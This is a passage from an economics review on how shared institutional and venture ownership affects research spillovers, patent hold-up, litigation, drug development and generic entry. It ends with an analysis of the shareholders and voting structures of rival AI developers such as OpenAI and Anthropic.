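The models so far hold the knowledge spillover, β, fixed, but shared owners might raise it by getting firms to exchange results, license patents or drop lawsuits. Research could then rise in cases where the models predict a fall. Suppose two firms sell identical products and choose research and output together, with b = 1, γ = 2 and a − c₀ = 1. At β = 0.2, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cuts each firm's research from 0.208 to 0.194. If the shared owners also get the firms to share enough knowledge to raise β to 0.4, research instead rises to 0.226. Output per firm still falls, from 0.417 to 0.376, so customers pay more despite the extra research.

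### Joint ventures and alliances

Formal agreements are the easiest kind of sharing to observe. He and Huang (2017), in *Product Market Competition in a World of Cross-Ownership*, argue that shared owners can help rivals reach such agreements. Research partners cannot write a contract that covers every possible result, so each worries that the other will keep valuable results for itself. An investor with large stakes in both can press either firm to honor the agreement, or threaten to sell that firm's shares. The investor may also spot opportunities for joint work that the rivals would miss because they hide their plans from each other.

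He and Huang use "cross-ownership" to mean common ownership by a blockholder, an institution that owns at least 5% of each firm. Like the BlackRock test in the previous section, their study uses mergers between financial institutions. Its mergers gave two rivals a common blockholder. The sample covers 2,910 US listed firms and 49 mergers between 1983 and 2011.

In the three years after pairs of firms became co-owned, they formed more joint ventures and alliances with each other, or made more acquisitions, than similar pairs did. If no pair made more than one deal, the estimates amount to roughly two extra deals per hundred pairs, compared with a sample average of about 0.4 per hundred. The count includes marketing alliances and acquisitions, so only some of the deals would have involved shared research.

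He and Huang also found that firms obtained more patents per dollar of R&D after gaining a common blockholder. The increase was about a tenth of a standard deviation. They suggest that the firms shared know-how and coordinated their research, but they did not observe either directly. The ratio would also rise if firms cut R&D.

Lewellen and Lowry (2021), in *Does Common Ownership Really Increase Firm Coordination?*, challenge the use of these mergers to establish causation. The 64 mergers they identified between 1980 and 2015 were spread fairly evenly over time, but nearly half of the affected firms gained their common owner in 2008 or 2009, during the financial crisis. These firms also spent an average of 7% of their assets on R&D, compared with 2% for the comparison firms, and research-intensive firms did better after the crisis regardless of who owned them.

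When Lewellen and Lowry used comparison firms from other industries, common ownership seemed to raise profits and cut R&D by 0.4% of assets. Both effects disappeared when they left out the 2008–2009 mergers or chose more similar comparison firms. The same problem could affect the test by Antón and colleagues, which uses BlackRock's 2009 merger.

Lewellen and Lowry also found no increase in collaboration. Only 0.08% of newly co-owned pairs of firms merged or formed a joint venture or alliance within three years, the same share as in the comparison group. The comparison group had only two deals among 2,448 pairs, too few for a precise test. Still, He and Huang's estimates imply an increase of two deals per hundred pairs, which would have been hard to miss. The studies constructed their pairs differently, which may explain part of the difference in results, but the evidence that shared owners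 create joint ventures is weak.

### Learning without an agreement

A firm can also learn from another firm's inventions without a contract. Kostovetsky and Manconi (2017), in *Common Institutional Ownership and Diffusion of Innovation*, looked for such learning in patent citations, a patent's references to earlier inventions. They found that firms cite each other's patents more when they share institutional owners.

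Investors may choose firms that already work on similar technologies. To address this, Kostovetsky and Manconi studied firms that moved between the Russell 1000, an index of the thousand largest US listed companies, and the Russell 2000, an index of the next two thousand. As with additions to the S&P 500, a switch should give a firm more owners in common with the companies in its new index. Firms that switched received more citations from companies in the index they joined. Kostovetsky and Manconi found similar results for firms affected by mergers between financial institutions.

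The index test depends on ownership changing when a firm switches indexes, and this may not happen. Lewellen and Lowry examined nearly 2,000 moves from the Russell 1000 to the Russell 2000 and found no rise in common ownership by institutions. Wei and Young (*Selection Bias or Treatment Effect?*, 2024) corrected a bias in how earlier studies ranked firms and also found no significant jump in institutional ownership at the boundary. If ownership did not change, something else must explain the extra citations. For example, a company that has shrunk may start to work on problems closer to those of other small companies. The merger test does not have this weakness, but the financial crisis could distort it too.

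Citations are also an uncertain measure of learning. Geng, Hau and Lai (2016), in *Technological Progress and Ownership Structure*, report that patent examiners add about 63% of the citations in an average patent. The inventor may never have read those earlier patents. More citations between co-owned firms could therefore mean that their research has become more similar rather than that they have learned from each other. Firms may also cite a patent more openly when they don't expect its owner to demand a fee, since some consultants search citations for companies that might need a licence. Data on licences, joint patents or engineers moving between firms would show the transfer of useful knowledge more directly.

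If knowledge passes between co-owned firms, it may do so partly through shared directors. In Geng, Hau and Lai's data, 11% of firms had a director who also sat on the board of a company whose patents they cited. These firms' shareholder overlap with the companies they cited was more than twice that of other firms.

Investors can also pass on information through share prices. Singapore Management University describes research in which investors who own several firms in an industry understand it better, and managers use this information when choosing investments. However, *Gradual Information Diffusion Across Commonly Owned Firms* finds that common ownership can slow the spread of information from one company's share price to another's. In either case, the information concerns business prospects, so it might help a firm choose projects, but it wouldn't give its engineers a rival's technical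 results, which is what β measures.

Other studies find more innovation under shared ownership but don't observe the learning itself. Kini, Lee and Shen's *Common Institutional Ownership and Product Market Threats* (2023) uses mergers between financial institutions and finds that common ownership generally led to more product development, especially where firms could more easily use each other's knowledge. Chen's *Common Ownership along the Supply Chain and Supplier Innovations* (2021) finds that suppliers that share owners with their customers invest more in innovation and produce more and better innovations. Suppliers usually take little business from their customers, so theory predicts more research in this case even if shared owners leave β unchanged.

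### Patent hold-up

Firms may also fail to share technology because they cannot agree on a price in time. Patent hold-up occurs when a firm has already invested in a product that requires another party's patent, so the patent owner can demand a large share of the proceeds.

For example, firm A owns a patent on a battery material. Firm B could spend $40 million developing a battery that uses the material, then earn $60 million from selling it. After spending the money, B would still need A's permission to sell. If they split the $60 million equally, B pays A $30 million and loses $10 million overall. B expects this and never starts, so the two firms miss a combined gain of $20 million.

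A and B could avoid the problem by agreeing on a smaller fee before B starts. But B doesn't yet know exactly what it will invent, and if it explains its plans, A might pursue the idea itself.

An investor with 10% of each firm would gain $3 million on A and lose $1 million on B if the project went ahead. The net gain of $2 million does not depend on the licence fee, which only moves money between two companies in which the investor has equal stakes. If the fee stays at $30 million, the project is worth −10 + 30λ (in millions of dollars) to B, so B goes ahead when λ is above one third. If the battery needed patents from two other firms and all three split the $60 million equally, B would lose $20 million and would go ahead only if λ were above one half. Hold-up is therefore a bigger problem for products that use many patents.

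The shared owner's interest also depends on the size of its stake in each firm. With 10% of A and 2% of B, an investor would gain $2.8 million from the project. With the stakes reversed, it would lose $0.4 million and want B to stay out unless A accepted a lower fee.

In *Does shareholder overlap alleviate patent holdup?*, Geng, Hau and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared owners reduce hold-up at 3,487 US listed firms between 1991 and 2017. They assumed that a firm might need a licence for the patents it cites. Citations are a rough guide to which licences a firm needs, but in data on lawsuits, firms in the same industry were about 17 times as likely to be in a patent dispute if one had cited the other's patents.

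The researchers measured the ownership overlap between two firms by taking the smaller of each investor's two stakes and adding these up. If one investor owns 3% of the citing firm and 2% of the cited firm, and another owns 5% and 6%, the overlap is 2% + 5%, or 7%. They left out exchange-traded funds, which they considered too passive to resolve conflicts. The measure ignores which firm an investor holds more of, so the two investors with unequal stakes in the battery example count the same.

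The table shows their estimates as the approximate change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in overlap. The last column uses a placebo test that replaces each cited company with a similar one in the same industry that the firm had not cited.

| Outcome | Overlap with cited companies | Overlap with similar companies it had not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to all of a firm's new patents | +53% | +0.1% |
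| Number of patents | +34% | +0.8% |
| Citations per patent | +7% | +1.0% |
| R&D spending | +6% | not reported |

Geng and colleagues describe the first effect as an increase of 10.55%, but that figure is the change in the logarithm of citations as a percentage of the average logarithm. The implied increase in the number of citations is much larger.

The R&D estimate is probably the most reliable because it compares each firm with itself over time. With controls only for year and industry, the estimate is about 15 times as large, so most of that simple correlation reflects differences between firms. The patent estimates adjust for a firm's past success but do not compare it only with itself, so they may still reflect differences between firms that are unrelated to hold-up.

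None of the placebo estimates is statistically significant, which makes it less likely that investors were merely buying into promising industries. A second placebo, based on companies with similar technology, gave the same result. But overlap with the substitute companies averaged 15% to 18%, versus 6.6% with the cited companies, so the placebos do not closely match the original measure.

Geng and colleagues found no sign that investors anticipated conflicts and bought shares in both firms to profit from resolving them. In the years around a patent filing, ownership overlap with the cited companies changed in much the same way as overlap with the substitutes.

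In a stricter test, the 2016 study compared patents that the same firm filed in the same year. Patents that cited companies with more of the same shareholders as the firm later received more citations. This rules out explanations based on the firm as a whole, such as better management. Differences between fields could still explain the result, because large companies tend to have more overlapping shareholders and patents that build on their work may be in busier fields.

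Consistent with the theory, the link between overlap and citations was about 70% stronger in computers and electronics, where a product may need many patents, than in pharmaceuticals, where a product often depends on one new substance. Patents that looked intended for bargaining in legal disputes also made up a smaller share of filings at firms with more overlap, so a build-up of defensive patents is unlikely to explain the results.

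β covers benefits that another firm receives without payment, so reducing hold-up differs somewhat from raising β. A paid licence still lets one firm build on another's research, but the patent's owner receives part of the gain.

### Lawsuits and settlements

Shared owners also have reason to stop lawsuits between their companies. Suppose company A can sue company B and expects to win $8 million, with each side paying $5 million in legal costs. A would gain $3 million and B would lose $13 million, so A sues only if λ, the weight it puts on B's profit relative to its own, is below 3/13, or about 0.23. An investor with 10% of each company would lose $1 million, its share of their combined legal costs.

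Geng and colleagues compared 846 pairs of firms in patent lawsuits with 1,536 similar pairs that were not. In every pair, one firm had cited the other's patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in shareholder overlap was associated with a 12-percentage-point lower likelihood of litigation, about a third of the sample average. The sample was designed so that 36% of pairs were in litigation. The actual risk is about 0.17% for pairs in the same industry with a citation link, so the absolute reduction for a typical pair would be tiny.

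Chiao, Qiu and Wang (2020), in *Corporate innovation in a world of common ownership*, studied companies in the same industry. According to Antón and colleagues' summary, co-owned firms were less likely to be in patent litigation and settled their lawsuits faster. The study also linked common ownership to less patenting and R&D, so fewer legal conflicts need not mean more innovation.

These are correlations, and firms with the same shareholders may have less to fight about for other reasons. But there is some direct testimony that investors intervene. Geng and colleagues quote an officer of the pension fund TIAA-CREF, who said it had pressed Pennzoil and Texaco, and Apple and Microsoft, to resolve their disputes because it owned shares in both sides. The Pennzoil case concerned a takeover, not patents, but it shows that a large investor can notice a costly fight between its companies and try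 to end it. Pressing companies to settle requires much less technical knowledge than choosing their research projects.

A settlement can also restrict competition without spreading any technology. Xie and Gerakos (2020), in *The Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, studied lawsuits between makers of brand-name drugs and generic manufacturers. They found that settlements in which the brand-name company paid the generic firm to stay out of the market were more likely when the generic firm's shareholders owned more of the brand-name company. To show that settlements spread knowledge, researchers would need to know their terms, such as whether they included a licence or a promise not to compete.

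### Which owners make a difference

In the 2016 study, the link between shareholder overlap and patent success was much stronger for dedicated investors, who hold large stakes in a few companies for a long time, than for investors in general. It was also stronger when a few large shareholders accounted for most of the overlap. Such investors have more to gain from resolving a conflict and fewer other owners to coordinate with.

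Borochin, Yang and Zhang (2018), in *Common Ownership Types and Their Effects on Innovation and Competition*, used mergers between financial institutions and found that common ownership by dedicated investors raised the number of patents and citations from other firms, while other kinds of common ownership had the opposite effect.

He and Huang provide less direct evidence on owner types. They found larger gains in market share when the common owners were activist or dedicated institutions, but did not report results by owner type for joint ventures or patents per research dollar. Kostovetsky and Manconi's index test relies on funds that buy companies automatically, and it is the test with the least evidence that ownership changed at all. The case that passive index funds spread technical knowledge is therefore much weaker than the case that a few large, committed shareholders help resolve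 patent conflicts.

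## Evidence from drug development and venture-backed start-ups

Drug development can be studied project by project, which helps researchers examine whether a firm dropped a particular project because its owners also held a rival. Company-wide R&D budgets and patent counts cannot show this. New drugs go through trials in a fixed order: Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients. Outsiders can see which disease a company is pursuing, which stage it has reached and often when it gives up. Many rivals also pursue the same targets. In May 2025, LifeSciVC, a venture investor's blog, counted more than 200 programmes for obesity drugs of the GLP-1 type, which imitate a gut hormone.

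A shared owner could change such a race by ending a duplicate project, which saves money but removes a second attempt at the drug. It could also keep a finished product off the market, which saves little research spending and leaves patients paying monopoly prices. Or it could move money from one company to another, which need not change the total amount of research. The evidence for each outcome comes from different companies and different kinds of investor, although people often treat the three as one effect.

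### When a co-owned rival pulls ahead

Venture capital (VC) firms buy stakes in young private companies. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2019) examines what a drug start-up does after a competitor makes progress on a closely related project. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the data cover 1,045 Phase I projects at 481 US start-ups with 764 VC investors. Of these start-ups, 39% shared an investor with a close competitor.

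In 2012, for example, the venture capital firm NEA had stakes in two Boston start-ups with obesity drugs in Phase I trials, Intarcia and Rhythm Pharmaceuticals. By December, Rhythm's drug had moved to Phase II. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which abandoned its obesity project and turned to diabetes.

Intarcia might have done this under any owner, since a rival's success is bad news for any company that is behind. The relevant comparison is therefore between lagging start-ups that share an investor with the leader and those that don't. Li and colleagues found that those with a shared investor were less likely to advance their own project or obtain VC funding. The shared investors also steered them towards new projects that did not overlap with the leader's, and arranged financing alliances with large drug companies working in those areas.

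This comparison removes the effect of bad news that reaches every laggard, but investors still choose which companies to back. A VC firm that specialises in one disease may pick start-ups that are unusually close rivals, so the leader's progress would hurt the laggard more than usual even if the investor did nothing. Two further results make it less likely that this selection fully explains the effects. The funding effects were stronger for less diversified VC firms and for those with larger stakes, which have more power to hold a project back. Closeness between the start-ups would not by itself explain why the size of the investor's stake matters.

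Other VC firms often did not replace the money that a shared investor withheld. They may have agreed that the project was poor, or they may have assumed that an investor with inside knowledge had a good reason to leave. In the second case, one firm's decision to protect its other holding could end a promising project.

### Saved costs and market power

An investor may stop a project because it duplicates another or because a second drug would lower prices. These two motives are easy to confuse, as the following example shows. Start-up A leads and has a 50% chance of success. Start-up B has a 30% chance, independent of A's. A drug with no competitor earns $300 million, but if both succeed, each earns $100 million. The table shows the value of continuing B's project, in millions of dollars, to B alone and to an owner who weighs both firms equally (λ = 1). The last column is calculated as if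 two successful drugs would still earn $300 million in total.

| Cost of continuing B | Value to B alone | Value to both firms | Value to both firms if competition did not lower profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | +35 | +5 | +20 |
| $40 million | +20 | −10 | +5 |
| $50 million | +10 | −20 | −5 |

If B's project costs $25 million, the shared owner lets it continue. At $40 million, the owner stops it only because a second drug would reduce the two firms' total profit. At $50 million, the owner would stop it even if prices stayed high, because the project would not be worth its cost to the two firms. An independent owner would continue in all three cases. Stopping the project reduces the chance that patients get at least one drug from 65% to 50%, and the chance that they get two from 15% to zero.

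Taylor and colleagues found signs of both motives. The effects were stronger where research cost more, as expected under the duplication motive. They were also stronger where the two projects used similar technology and where there was less existing competition. In the final version of the study, published in 2023, the researchers interpret these last two results as evidence that investors wanted market power for the surviving project.

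The result on existing competition is the better evidence for market power, because removing one of two competing drugs creates a monopoly, while removing one of ten barely affects the price. The result on similar technology is harder to interpret. Similar technology makes two drugs closer substitutes but also more likely to fail for the same reason, so the second attempt is worth less.

In an earlier version of their study, Li and colleagues stressed the harm, writing that shared ownership leads VC firms to stifle competition, but only when there are few competitors, the VC stakes are larger, the technologies are similar and the projects are at an early stage. In the later version, they add that shared VC ownership seems to bring social benefits by making innovation more efficient.

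Part of the evidence for those benefits is the number of approved drugs in a category divided by all the VC funding for start-ups active in it. Categories with more common ownership had higher ratios. Knowledge at Wharton notes that this correlation does not establish cause. A higher ratio can also come with fewer drugs. If a category goes from ten approvals for $5 billion to nine for $4 billion, approvals per billion dollars rise from 2 to 2.25, but patients have one fewer drug. Whether the saving is worth that loss depends on how much the missing drug would have helped them and what else the $1 billion could pay for.

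*Welfare Effects of Common Ownership by Venture Capital Firms* (Arnold) proposed to measure the benefit and the harm on the same scale by modelling both investors' decisions during drug development and the later market for the drugs. Without such an estimate, the finding that shared investors hold back laggards is considerably better supported than the conclusion that society gains from it.

### Generic drugs that arrive late or never

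A generic drug is a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug whose legal protection has ended. Its maker learns nothing new that could help the brand-name company, so knowledge spillovers (β) are almost absent. The generic is the follower in a race to enter a market, and in theory a higher λ usually delays its entry.

Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2025), in *Common Ownership and Market Entry*, cite estimates that deterring entry is worth about $4.3 billion to a brand-name company on average, while the right to enter is worth about $204 million to a generic maker. If a single generic caused the whole loss, its maker would stay out at any λ above 204/4,300, or about 0.05. An additional generic does less damage when others are certain to enter. If it cost the brand-name company only another $400 million, its maker would stay out only at a λ above 0.51.

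Such weights are plausible for some companies. Johnson & Johnson, which mostly sells brand-name drugs, and the generic maker Mylan had the same three largest shareholders: BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Across pairs of listed brand-name and generic companies, the generic maker's ten largest shareholders together owned an average of 51% of it and 6.5% of the brand-name company. The 51% stake was worth $3.7 billion and the 6.5% stake $7.6 billion. If those ten shareholders acted as one investor and controlled the generic maker completely, λ would be about 6.5/51, or 0.13. In the illustration, a λ of that size keeps out a lone entrant but not one of many entrants.

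Newham and colleagues examined 395 US drug markets that generics entered, or that lost patent protection, between 2004 and 2014. They matched each brand-name drug with every generic maker that had experience with the same form, such as tablets or injections, which gave 34,144 possible entries. They checked whether each maker entered within six quarters after protection ended. US regulators keep generic applications secret until approval, so each company has to decide whether to enter without knowing which others will.

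For each pair of companies, the researchers measured shared ownership in the year before protection ended. One measure was λ, calculated on the assumption that shareholders' control is proportional to their shares. Another was the fraction of the generic maker's five largest shareholders who were also among the brand-name company's five largest. A third was the fraction of all holdings of at least 1% in the two companies that belonged to investors in both.

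A one-standard-deviation rise in shared ownership reduced the generic maker's probability of entry by 13% to 16%, depending on the measure, which would lower a 10% chance of entry to between 8.4% and 8.7%. The estimates allow for the generic maker's experience, the size of the market and the number of substitute drugs. Strong links had a much larger effect than weak ones, but they were uncommon. Common investors held more than half of the combined large holdings in only 582 of the 10,453 distinct pairs. Even strong links had a smaller effect than outright ownership of the generic maker by the brand-name company.

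Ownership might be related to entry for other reasons, so Newham and colleagues also used membership of stock-market indexes for drug companies. Index funds invest in the companies in an index regardless of which drugs those companies plan to copy. The result held up, which is useful support, but companies also join an index because they have grown, and a growing generic maker may choose different drugs to copy. The researchers assumed that private companies shared no investors with their rivals. They found only three such links in a venture-investment database, although they thought the database was incomplete.

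Newham and colleagues found that markets with more shared ownership had fewer generic entrants in total, got their first generic later and were more likely to have none. Other companies therefore did not fully replace the generic makers that stayed out, which would have limited the harm to patients. The effect was largest in big markets and among the most experienced generic makers. Less experienced ones may find entry too expensive to replace them. One company's absence can also discourage others with the same shareholders, because the next entrant would then be breaking an intact monopoly and would destroy more profit.

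This is the best evidence that shared ownership delays a rival's entry, but it concerns a product that has already been invented. Shared ownership could encourage new research, because a brand-name company that expects a longer monopoly has more to gain from discovering a drug, as in Stenbacka and Van Moer's model of product innovation. Patients, however, would pay higher prices.

### Patent challenges that end in a payment

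Under US law, a generic maker can seek to enter the market before all of the brand-name company's patents expire by disputing them in a "Paragraph IV" challenge. The brand-name company often sues, and the two may settle. Newham and colleagues cite Helland and Seabury's finding that challenges increase generic entry but settlements effectively reverse the increase.

The payments that Xie and Gerakos linked to shared ownership can benefit both companies even when they have no owner in common. A monopoly usually earns more than two competitors do together, so the brand-name company can pay its challenger to stay out of the market and still earn more than it would under competition. Shared ownership lowers the payment the challenger will accept. Suppose entry would earn the generic maker $200 million and cost the brand-name company $1 billion. An independent generic maker would demand at least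 $200 million. At λ = 0.1, the generic maker also counts a tenth of what the brand-name company saves, which is $1 billion minus the payment, so it would accept anything above about $111 million.

If the payment is $150 million, the generic maker's shareholders give up $50 million. An investor who owns 10% of the generic maker and 1% of the brand-name company loses $5 million on the generic maker and gains $8.5 million on the brand-name company.

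Researchers can look for such transfers in share prices. Xie and Gerakos measured shared ownership as the stake that the generic maker's shareholders held in the brand-name company, relative to their stake in the generic maker. A fuller version of the study, *Institutional Horizontal Shareholdings and Generic Entry in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Gerakos and Xie, 2019), found that the brand-name company's shares rose more around the settlement when this measure was higher.

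*Fake Entry* reports that a generic maker was more likely to be the first to challenge a patent when its largest shareholders had financial interests in the brand-name company. After a challenge, these links predicted settlements in which the generic maker took a payment and delayed entry. The brand-name company's shares rose and the generic maker's fell, but shareholders with interests in both gained overall. The fall in the generic maker's shares is hard to explain if it was simply getting the best price for staying out, though investors might have read the settlement as a sign that its legal case was weak.

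The first generic maker to challenge a patent also affects other generic makers, because US law gives it six months without other generic competitors if it succeeds. A first challenger that is friendly to the brand-name company can therefore delay more hostile ones. These studies find associations within court disputes, whereas Newham and colleagues include markets where nobody sued. Since both find less competition from generics, the result does not depend on how courts and companies handle patent cases.

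### Start-ups that grow with a shared investor

Start-ups outside drug development also share venture investors. In *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, Grennan and Lowry (2024) see great potential for collaboration and efficiency in the rise of these investors, but add that questions remain. If these investors mainly sacrificed one company for another, founders would have good reason to avoid them.

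Eldar, Grennan and Waldock, in *Common Ownership and Startup Growth*, found that start-ups with shared investors did better on average. An investor who sits on a company's board can be sued for taking a business opportunity to a competitor. The study used the fact that US states introduced exemptions from this liability at different times, which made it safer to back rivals. After the changes, common ownership increased and more directors served on the boards of competing companies. Start-ups with shared investors raised more capital over more funding rounds, failed less often and had more successful exits (stock-market listings or sales).

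Eldar and colleagues' findings seem to contradict Li and colleagues' study of drug start-ups because the two studies measure different things. Intarcia, for example, kept working on diabetes after its obesity project ended. Eldar and colleagues would count the survival of such a company as a success, whereas Li and colleagues would count the end of its project as reduced competition. Some of the exits that Eldar and colleagues count as successful were also sales to another start-up with the same investor, which can reward the founders but still remove an independent competitor.

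The timing of the laws makes it less likely that investors merely picked better companies. But the exemptions may have helped start-ups in other ways, for instance by making experienced directors more willing to join their boards, so shared ownership may not explain all of the gain.

Even when common ownership benefits start-ups on average, it can help some at the expense of their rivals. Leccese (2025) grouped technology start-ups by the order in which a VC firm backed them. Start-ups backed after the firm had already invested in the same business area raised more capital and were more likely to get further funding than start-ups that shared no investor with a competitor. The start-up backed first gained if the firm invested in the competitor in the same year. Otherwise it was at a disadvantage, which grew as the firm backed more competitors.

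The main results on drug start-ups concern what the laggard loses. They do not establish that the leader receives the money or finishes sooner because of it. Leccese's result is more direct evidence of where the money goes, and it suggests that the money goes to the newcomer, who may or may not be the technical leader.

Competition for the investor's money may also limit what the companies learn from each other. Antón and colleagues cite a study by González-Uribe, who found that knowledge spillovers between companies with the same VC firm were smaller when the companies drew on the same fund, and so competed for the same money, than when different funds within the firm financed them.

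### The power to withhold money

A VC firm has control that an index fund lacks, because a start-up without revenue needs new funding to continue and its existing investors can refuse to provide it. These investors often sit on the board as well. An index fund mostly buys its shares from other shareholders, so selling them takes no money from the company's research. It can vote and meet with management, but it usually holds only a few per cent of the shares.

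Shareholdings alone are therefore a poor guide to λ in a start-up. Suppose a VC firm owns 20% of each of two rivals, and the founders of each own the other 80% and no part of the rival. If control is proportional to shares, λ is 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06. If the VC firm has half the control because the company needs its money, λ is 0.2. If it can decide alone whether a project continues, λ for that decision is 1. The same holding could leave a drug project almost untouched or end it, and its effect may change once the start-up has its own income.

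VC firms also use this power for reasons other than managing rivalry. ProMarket describes research on biotechnology companies in which investors applied the most pressure when a fund was close to liquidation, which may favour quick projects over ambitious ones. It also describes an investor in the drug company Acerta that had backed a competing leukaemia drug, and explains that such an investor may press one company to switch to another disease. An investor could end the same project for either reason, so a researcher who sees a lagging project stop has to check the fund's age as well as its other holdings.

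Large venture-style investors can influence companies long after the laboratory stage. Antón and colleagues cite SoftBank's Vision Fund, which took large stakes in rival ride-hailing companies. Competition authorities were concerned that the fund was using its influence to reduce competition between them.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were prominent among the shared owners in the generic-entry study, although index funds cannot cut off a drug company's money. Entering a market is a single, costly decision that senior managers almost have to make themselves. Newham and colleagues suggest that shareholders' interests can therefore influence entry more easily than prices, which specialised teams set routinely. All three measures of ownership gave similar results, so the study cannot establish whether investors stayed silent about entry or whether managers considered their shareholders'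 other holdings unprompted.

The difference in control also affects how well each finding applies to companies such as AI developers, some of whose investors finance them directly. The study of drug start-ups is more relevant where a company depends on its shared investor for the next round of funding. The generic-entry study is more relevant where the shared owners are dispersed funds and a company is deciding whether to launch a product that would take a large, established profit from another company those funds own.

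## Who owns rival AI developers, and how much say shared owners have

Shared investors are now common among frontier AI developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are direct competitors. In June 2026 WIRED counted about 90 venture capital firms and other money managers that had invested in both. These investors made up almost 42% of OpenAI's backers and nearly a third of Anthropic's, NDTV reported. In September the New York Times counted at least 95, in an article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*. Both counts use data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment. Many of the shared investors had also backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which his company SpaceX bought in 2026.

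These percentages are based on the number of investors, not the size of their stakes. The profit weight, λ, depends on stakes and control, and most of these investors probably own very little. Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors before it listed its shares. Even well-known venture firms such as Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq have stakes of as little as 1%, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026). By contrast, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber. Both firms had partners on the companies' boards.

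Some of the shared investors bought their shares from employees or earlier investors, so they never negotiated with the developer. Almost 30 of the shared investors in WIRED's count are private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often diversify. A few large backers invested in only one of the rivals: Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures in OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst in Anthropic. These backers lower λ because they gain nothing when the other developer does well.

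### The technology companies' stakes

The largest outside shareholders are technology companies, most of which also supply the developers with chips or computing power. The Amazon and Google figures below come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Siegler (2026) estimated the others in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* in March, before Anthropic sold more shares.

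| Shareholder | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | 2%, rising to 6% if it invests everything it has promised |
| Google | 13.4% | none listed |
| Microsoft | 1.3% in March | 23% |
| Nvidia | 2.6% in March | 4% |

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI may be larger than Siegler's figure, which allows for the new shares that OpenAI was then selling. Microsoft's quarterly report for March 2026 gives about 27%, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft and Nvidia also bought more of Anthropic in November. Anthropic (2026) announced that they were among seven companies that together paid about $26.0 billion for shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Google paid about $10 billion of that.

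Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is larger than 14.6% because it also holds notes that can convert into shares. Full conversion would give Amazon 23.6% of the company. Amazon cannot convert the notes while it owns more than 12% of Anthropic, a limit it chose not to waive for the offering, but the notes already gain value when Anthropic does.

An investor with shares in both developers can still gain or lose when value moves from one to the other. By the table's figures, if $1 billion of value moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, Amazon would lose $146 million on Anthropic and gain at most $60 million on OpenAI. Microsoft would lose $13 million and gain $230 million. Only Nvidia would come close to breaking even, losing $26 million and gaining $40 million. Nvidia therefore most resembles the common owner in the standard models, although it also sells chips to both companies and may care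 more about those sales than about its shares.

Google is a case of cross-ownership, because it owns part of Anthropic and sells Gemini models that compete with Claude. The New York Times article says Google also has a stake in OpenAI, but Siegler's breakdown of OpenAI's large corporate shareholders doesn't include one. Each dollar of profit that Gemini takes from Anthropic costs Google 13.4 cents as a shareholder, so Google's λ towards Anthropic is about 0.13. Anthropic has no matching reason to care about Google's profit. Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but this doesn't reduce Google's λ, because Google controls Gemini regardless.

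Commercial ties could raise that weight. Google keeps a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud service. Suppose, using invented prices, that a $100 sale leaves Anthropic with a profit of $30 and Google with a fee of $10. If Gemini takes the sale, Google loses about $4 through its stake in Anthropic and $10 in fees, or 47% of what Anthropic loses. The rent Anthropic pays Google for computing power matters less here. Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity, so one lost sale would not reduce the minimum payment.

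### Who has the votes

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 19, 2026, but the people who buy them cannot control the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator in October, sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
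| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders set up | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few limited matters | No |

Members of Anthropic's trust are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The founders' company has a majority of the votes for the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, but that the trust would take over once enough founders had left.

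Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to investment funds, those funds could vote, but they would share the remaining 49.9% with every other Class A holder.

OpenAI's shareholders have less control. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole right to appoint directors of the company that runs the business, according to Not For Private Gain's *november update*. It can also halt the release of a model. Its right to remove directors is not exclusive, so others may be able to force a director out, but they cannot choose the replacement. The Foundation's holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A controller whose money is all in OpenAI would have a λ of zero towards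 Anthropic, unless its charitable purpose gave it another reason to care how a rival fared.

Founders also dominate several other developers. Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes before the company bought xAI, according to press reports of a regulatory filing. The purchase and SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026 will have changed both figures. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Anthropic's share classes borrow ideas from Zuckerberg and Musk, according to the title of Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

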